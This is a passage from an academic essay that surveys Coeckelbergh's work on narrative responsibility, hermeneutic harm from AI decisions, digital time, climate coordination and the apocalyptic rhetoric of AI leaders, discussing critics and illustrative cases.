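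His worry about other people's aims gives a better reason. A company may profit from a story that is bad for the person living it, who may discover this too late. On this view, the company wronged Daniel by using his wish to be healthy for its own purposes without making this clear to him. That is an ordinary moral complaint, and others can demand that the company change its app.

Mollema (2025) argues in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* that language models can erode communities' own ways of making sense of things. If people increasingly describe their lives in a model's terms, they still interpret their lives, but they may have fewer kinds of story to choose from.

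### Stories as a source of transparency

In 2022, Chubb and colleagues took up the idea of narrative responsibility, describing it as "responsible storytelling" and calling it an emerging field of AI ethics. They were concerned with stories that help the public separate hype from reality, whereas Coeckelbergh primarily meant a task that people have towards themselves.

In *Narrativity and responsible and transparent ai practices*, Hayes and Fitzpatrick (2024) build directly on his concept. They argue that stories can make AI transparent, meaning that particular people can get information they can understand and use for their purpose. For example, an automated border gate may stop a traveller, perhaps an asylum seeker, because of a problem with her documents. A technical report can explain why the gate stayed shut, and her story can also show whether an officer was free to overrule it and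 whether anyone listened to her.

They associate hermeneutic responsibility with reading and writing stories, and moral responsibility with "authorship", which means making worthwhile stories come true. This connects Coeckelbergh's idea more clearly with action. Imagining a border where officers can always overrule the gate is hermeneutic work, and the government then has a moral responsibility to consider creating such a border.

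Hayes and Fitzpatrick also want to hear from the people who mine minerals for AI hardware and the poorly paid workers who help train AI models. This challenges Reijers and Coeckelbergh's design method, because designers who study only how people use a tool may miss the exploitation that went into making it.

They admit that stories are "no panacea" for opaque algorithms, since some calculations may be too complex to put into a story. But they count counterfactual explanations as a kind of story, such as "the bank would have approved your loan if your credit rating had been higher". Such an explanation can tell an applicant what would have changed the decision, but she may also want to know whether the bank's rule was fair.

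### When people cannot make sense of what happened

Coeckelbergh warns that people who fail to make sense of their situation may fall into anxiety and despair. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) examine a similar danger, "hermeneutic harm", which is the pain people suffer when they remain unable to make sense of an event in their lives. They cite his 2019 argument about explanation but do not engage with his paper on narrative responsibility. In their account, people compare what happened with what they expected, then reinterpret the event or change their expectations, and harm can follow when neither works.

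Rebera and colleagues illustrate this with five invented cases. In one, a company's AI system rejects a very strong job applicant, and nobody can say why. In another, a bank refuses a business owner a loan and sends her a huge data file that she cannot interpret, and its technical staff cannot tell her how particular parts of her application affected the result. In a different version of the loan case, a bank manager meets her, explains the refusal, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. She may still think the bank's criteria are wrong, but she can make sense of its decision.

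The remaining cases involve violence. A self-driving car hits a pedestrian on a crossing because its software calculates that stopping would cause a pile-up. An autonomous weapon attacks a crowd of civilians and kills hundreds after a doubtful identification of an enemy commander, who turns out not to be there.

Rebera and colleagues conclude that explainable AI could reduce the harm in cases like the job and loan applications but cannot remove the risk. The pedestrian may understand the car's calculation perfectly, but the explanation confirms that the car's software traded her safety for other people's, which she expected no one to do.

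Invented cases cannot show how often such harm occurs or whether AI has made it more common. A human driver who deliberately hit the pedestrian to prevent a pile-up would also violate her expectations. But the cases support Coeckelbergh's view that someone may be unable to make sense of an event even after a full explanation. The bank manager case adds to his account because the business owner has to make sense of the refusal herself but also depends on how someone else treats her.

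Rebera and colleagues also hold that when a person is making sense of an event, the truth of an account matters less than whether it is coherent and fits the person's wider beliefs. A chatbot might therefore comfort Mara with a false account of the crash. Coeckelbergh would have to appeal to moral responsibility to object, since the false account might serve her hermeneutic needs very well.

### Doubts about the concept

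De Vaujany, Leclercq-Vandelannoitte and colleagues criticise Coeckelbergh's idea in *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age*, a paper in *MIS Quarterly*. They credit him with recognising that technologies take part in making meaning. But they think his concept risks diluting responsibility, because he does not explain how to trace an action to the person who did it, how to divide responsibility in practice, or how to create better stories.

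De Vaujany and colleagues also think Coeckelbergh overlooks imputation, Ricoeur's term for attributing an action to its author. On the social network X, for example, algorithms may combine someone's post with other people's posts and make her look racist, whatever she meant. The platform has helped make her responsible in other people's eyes. De Vaujany and colleagues therefore study how people *become* responsible, including how they take responsibility for what happens next.

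Coeckelbergh can answer the complaint about tracing actions, since he keeps causal and moral responsibility for that work. He says less about how to create better stories. Imputation also helps to explain what happened to Daniel. Resetting his count to zero made the lost streak look like his failure, though Daniel could equally have attributed it to his father's illness or to the company's choice of target.

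A broader objection is that the word "responsibility" obscures moral problems. It suggests a simple scene of a defendant answering to a judge, and it covers several different things, such as giving reasons, deserving blame and paying compensation. In complicated cases involving AI, asking about each of these separately may be clearer. This objection is about who is responsible for the behaviour of AI systems, not about narrative responsibility, but it has some force there too. Nobody can blame Mara for failing to make sense of her brother's death, and she owes no one compensation for it. "Task", a word Coeckelbergh also uses, would fit her situation better.

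"Responsibility" is a better word when someone's story affects other people. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) draws on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young to argue that people must examine AI together and justify its use to those it affects. Suppose a government defends automated welfare checks with a story about widespread fraud. The claimants portrayed as suspects in this story can demand evidence for it and blame the government if it has none.

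## Shared time in digital life and climate change

Making sense of one's life takes time, and often the company of other people. In his 2023 book *Digital Technologies, Temporality, and the Politics of Co-Existence*, Coeckelbergh asks how people can live well and give meaning to their lives when digital technology keeps them hurried and distracted and they fear climate change and the end of humanity. The book has 92 pages and three chapters. Peloušek (2024) summarises each chapter in a review with the same title.

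### A present that is not present enough

The first chapter starts from the common complaint that people never have enough time and life is speeding up. Coeckelbergh thinks digital technologies tie people to the present yet leave them "hardly present" to themselves and others. According to Peloušek, he regards the present these technologies offer as more or less an illusion of the real one.

Bergson's idea of duration, in which each moment carries the earlier ones with it, suggests an explanation for this apparent contradiction. Someone scrolling through a feed sees a flood warning, then a friend's wedding, then an advert for shoes, and each item replaces the last in her attention. She is up to date but has no time to connect what she sees with what came before.

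The claim that life is speeding up is less certain. In *Technoperformances*, Coeckelbergh (2019) still listed it among his open questions. He also notes there that clocks can make people feel they have too little time. So life could feel more hurried even if a survey found that people had as much free time as before. Coeckelbergh has written about technology and the present since at least 2011, when he published a paper on microblogging and "the primacy of the present".

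### Technology use as performance

The second chapter combines process philosophy and Ricoeur's emplotment with technoperformance. This is Coeckelbergh's term for human activity with technology, understood on the model of dance, theatre and music. He developed it in the 2019 paper and in a book, *Moved by Machines* (2020). The paper responds to the philosopher Don Ihde and his followers, who study how artefacts change what a person perceives. Coeckelbergh thought they had neglected the moving body, other people and time, and he used dance to address the first, theatre the second and music the third.

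Coeckelbergh uses dance to draw attention to movement. A practised typist controls her phone but no longer thinks about her fingers, and the movement seems partly to happen by itself, as it does for a trained dancer. Because the keyboard's designers have already decided where her fingers must go, Coeckelbergh calls the technology a choreographer. He also uses the word in a stronger sense, to describe technology's influence on what people do and say. A running app can affect when, how far and how fast someone runs, and eventually how she organises her week.

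Coeckelbergh uses theatre to describe social life. The sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to a performance, with a front stage where people manage the impression they make and a backstage where they can relax. Coeckelbergh counts social media as a front stage. It can also direct people's behaviour elsewhere, for example when someone acts a certain way at a party because she plans to post about it. He asks whether people who use social media in their bedrooms still have a backstage.

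Coeckelbergh calls technology a conductor when it sets the rhythm and tempo of people's lives. An industrial machine sets the pace of the workers who operate it, and a digital calendar shows an office worker what to do at three o'clock. A meditation app is meant to change how time feels.

Users can also improvise, for example by using a pen as a weapon, which its designer never intended. Even then, they borrow a movement that people already make with knives. Coeckelbergh therefore prefers to say that people and technologies direct the performance together. But he doubts that a machine could perform in its own right, since it would need a body that it experiences, a social life and a lived sense of time.

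Coeckelbergh intends the word "director" to improve on Bruno Latour's description of technologies as "actants", things that act alongside people. Latour's example is a speed bump that slows down cars. Coeckelbergh objects that this leaves out the people who decided that drivers should slow down, and makes the bump sound like a fellow actor with whom a driver could negotiate. He would say that the bump and the planners direct the driver together. Including the planners is an improvement, but the metaphor is still imperfect because drivers cannot argue with a speed bump as actors often do with directors.

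A family dinner can show what performance adds to process and narrative. Suppose Nadia cooks on Sunday evening for her mother and her brother Sam. Their mother is telling them how she left home at seventeen when Sam's phone buzzes with a message from his manager. He looks at it for ten seconds. Their mother stops, says it was a long time ago anyway, and asks for the salad.

A log of the evening would show a ten-second interruption, but in a story the evening might become the night their mother almost told them why she left. Thinking of the dinner as a performance draws attention to how it went wrong. Sam reached for the phone before he had decided to, and began performing for his manager in front of his family. The message also came just before the part that mattered to his mother, whereas ten seconds during the washing-up would have done no harm. A good storyteller might include all these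 details, so the idea of performance does not replace narrative. It gives researchers a reason to look at bodies and timing, which they can easily miss if they treat a technology as a text.

### Many times at once

Coeckelbergh calls the world "multitemporal". Peloušek explains that people experience time differently from one another and from one activity to the next, and that digital technologies multiply these experiences. At Nadia's table, her mother remembers at her own pace while Nadia listens for the oven timer. Sam's manager works in Sydney, where it is already Monday morning.

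These times do not have equal force. The manager, at work on Monday, can interrupt the family's Sunday, but their mother can't interrupt a meeting in Sydney to tell her story. Coeckelbergh adapts Michel Foucault's concept of biopower, power that works by managing people's bodies and everyday lives, and says that digital technologies exercise it over their users. Nobody has ordered Sam to answer on a Sunday, but he has noticed that colleagues who reply quickly get the better projects, and the app shows his manager when he has read a message. If his family only tells him to put the phone away, they treat a demand from his employer as a bad habit of his.

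In the 2019 paper, Coeckelbergh uses the sociologist Judy Wajcman's research to ask whether people are becoming servants of their digital calendars. The dinner suggests that they may be serving other people through the calendar. A shared calendar that lets anyone book a free hour gives power to whoever books first, and its owner may notice only that the week is busy.

### Good times

The third chapter covers what people should do about this. Reijers and Coeckelbergh based their 2020 ethics of technology on the virtues. According to Peloušek, Coeckelbergh now moves away from a virtue ethics centred on the individual and proposes a "disciplined, non-romantic" ethics of technoperformances. The dinner example shows why someone might want this change. Even if Sam is patient and attentive, the evening can go wrong because his manager writes at eight o'clock.

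Coeckelbergh takes his model of a good occasion from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who used "focal" for things and practices that gather people and hold their attention. He connects Borgmann's "focal occasions" with the Greek *kairos*, the right moment. *Nature–culture relationship process* (2025) contrasts *kairos* with *chronos*, or measurable time, and describes the time of well-regulated human action as a mixture of both.

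That mixture helps explain how an ethics of right moments could be disciplined. Nadia cannot schedule the moment when her mother will feel like talking about leaving home. But the family can use the clock to make such a moment more likely, by eating at seven every Sunday and leaving their phones in the hall. They need not reject technology either, since a phone could help create a good evening if their aunt joined by video the following week and disputed their mother's version of events.

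*What Will Happen to Humanity in a Million Years?* (2025), a paper on the philosopher Gilbert Hottois, proposes a related test of whether a technology's rhythms match the existing or desired rhythms of human life. Including desired rhythms matters because existing ones can be unfair. If Nadia cooks every Sunday while Sam sits and talks, the existing rhythm of the dinner suits him much better than her. Banning phones would protect this arrangement without making it fair. A good time for the people at the table may depend on someone who hardly gets to sit down, so Coeckelbergh's ethics also needs a way to decide whose time counts.

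### The search for a common time

Coeckelbergh regards the making of time as political for whole societies too. He calls the present age, seen as a time ordered around humans, the "Anthropochrone". The word is modelled on "Anthropocene", the proposed name for an age in which humans change the whole planet. Peloušek reports that Coeckelbergh questions this human-centred way of thinking and urges people to take account of non-human beings, learn from other cultures and draw on sciences such as geology. The third chapter's title also contains the word "contemporalization", which Peloušek does not define.

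The philosopher Michelle Bastian argues that clock time seems to coordinate everything in social life but fails to coordinate people with urgent ecological changes. Suppose a government opens the fishing season on 1 May, after the fish have spawned. As the sea warms, the fish begin to spawn at a different time of year. The boats still all go out on the same morning, but the date no longer protects the fish. To correct it, the government has to track when the fish spawn.

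People who want to act together on climate change need some agreement about time, and this could threaten the many ways of living in time that Coeckelbergh wants to respect. Volpi and Cera describe the same difficulty in *Beyond Neoliberal Presentism*. They look for an idea of progress that would support adequate action to limit the climate crisis and adapt to it. They also want to preserve pluralism, and think prescribing one story of progress for everybody would be paternalistic, so they do not think it is enough to return to the modern belief in steady, linear progress.

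The conflict is smaller if a common time means only a common deadline. Countries could agree to stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere by the same year while their people kept different calendars, holidays and ideas about the future. But even a deadline favours some over others. A country that industrialised recently may object that a single date ignores the two centuries in which richer countries burned coal. To agree on a date, governments also have to agree on how much of the past should count. Someone also has to decide who represents fish in the negotiations.

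In his 2019 paper, Coeckelbergh asks who should shape the temporal structure of people's lives. He expects people and technologies to share control but otherwise leaves the question open. Peloušek's summary of the 2023 book mentions no person or institution that would set a common time, and no rule for when cultures disagree. According to his publication list, Coeckelbergh also wrote a 2023 paper with H. S. Sætra on a related problem, which its title calls the "technocracy-democracy dilemma" of AI and climate change.

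The book ends with a call for new beginnings inspired by the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Arendt held that people can always start something new, and that political action requires many different people acting together. Coeckelbergh could use this to argue that a common time should arise from such action and that no authority should impose it. This would protect plurality at the start, but people who agree on a beginning may still disagree about the schedule, and climate change will continue during the disagreement.

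### AI leaders as prophets

*Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) examines how prominent figures in AI speak on everyone's behalf about the end of the world. These "AI prophets" include OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. "Prophetic memory" means patterns of speech and behaviour that come from the Bible and that people can follow without noticing. "Collective future thought" means imagining, on behalf of a group, an event that has not yet happened. Coeckelbergh's 2021 papers examined how AI carries the past forward through data, while this one examines how the past recurs in the way people talk about AI.

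The closest parallel is between Harari and the prophet Jeremiah. Harari warned in 2024 that AI might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself" and leave the universe in "utter darkness". Jeremiah looked at the heavens and saw that "they had no light", which reverses the creation of light in Genesis. Lagerkvist and her co-authors add that a biblical prophet's presence was also a reason for hope, because it meant people might still avert the disaster. Harari likewise thinks humans can keep control of AI.

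Other AI leaders combine promises with warnings. In February 2022 Altman wrote that people could cure all diseases and colonise space, and in May 2023 he signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Musk warned in April 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation. That November, at an event for Tesla's armoured-looking Cybertruck, he joked that the company had "the finest in Apocalypse technology". Lagerkvist and colleagues argue that this mixture makes AI seem both dangerous and manageable, which gives its makers authority. They also suggest that such stories attract investment. They point out that executives keep investing while issuing warnings, but this does not show that the warnings attracted investment.

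To choose their material, they started with public figures who appeared often in the press in 2023, searched for texts that linked AI with the apocalypse, and picked those that displayed the rhetoric they wanted to examine. They say they did not aim to be comprehensive. The paper can therefore show what apocalyptic talk about AI is like, but not how much of the industry's talk is apocalyptic.

Some of the parallels are also loose. Lagerkvist and her colleagues compare Altman's habit of saying "we'll see" to the Hebrew titles for a prophet, which come from verbs of seeing. They admit that the phrase is common but reply that it matters who says it. However, a central banker who forecasts inflation also speaks with authority. When Harari denies being a prophet, they point out that Amos did too. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count as prophetic, it is hard to see what an AI leader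 could say that would count against the theory.

The paper ends by considering how to tell true prophets from false ones, since a warning that resembles Jeremiah's may still be true. In the Hebrew Bible, false prophets speak for the wrong god, speak without being sent, or make predictions that fail. The last test works for some of the AI leaders' promises. In 2022, for example, Altman predicted that language models would add to scientific knowledge, and AI systems have since done so in mathematics. The test works less well for warnings. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to confirm who predicted it, and if people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the prediction fails even though the warning was right.
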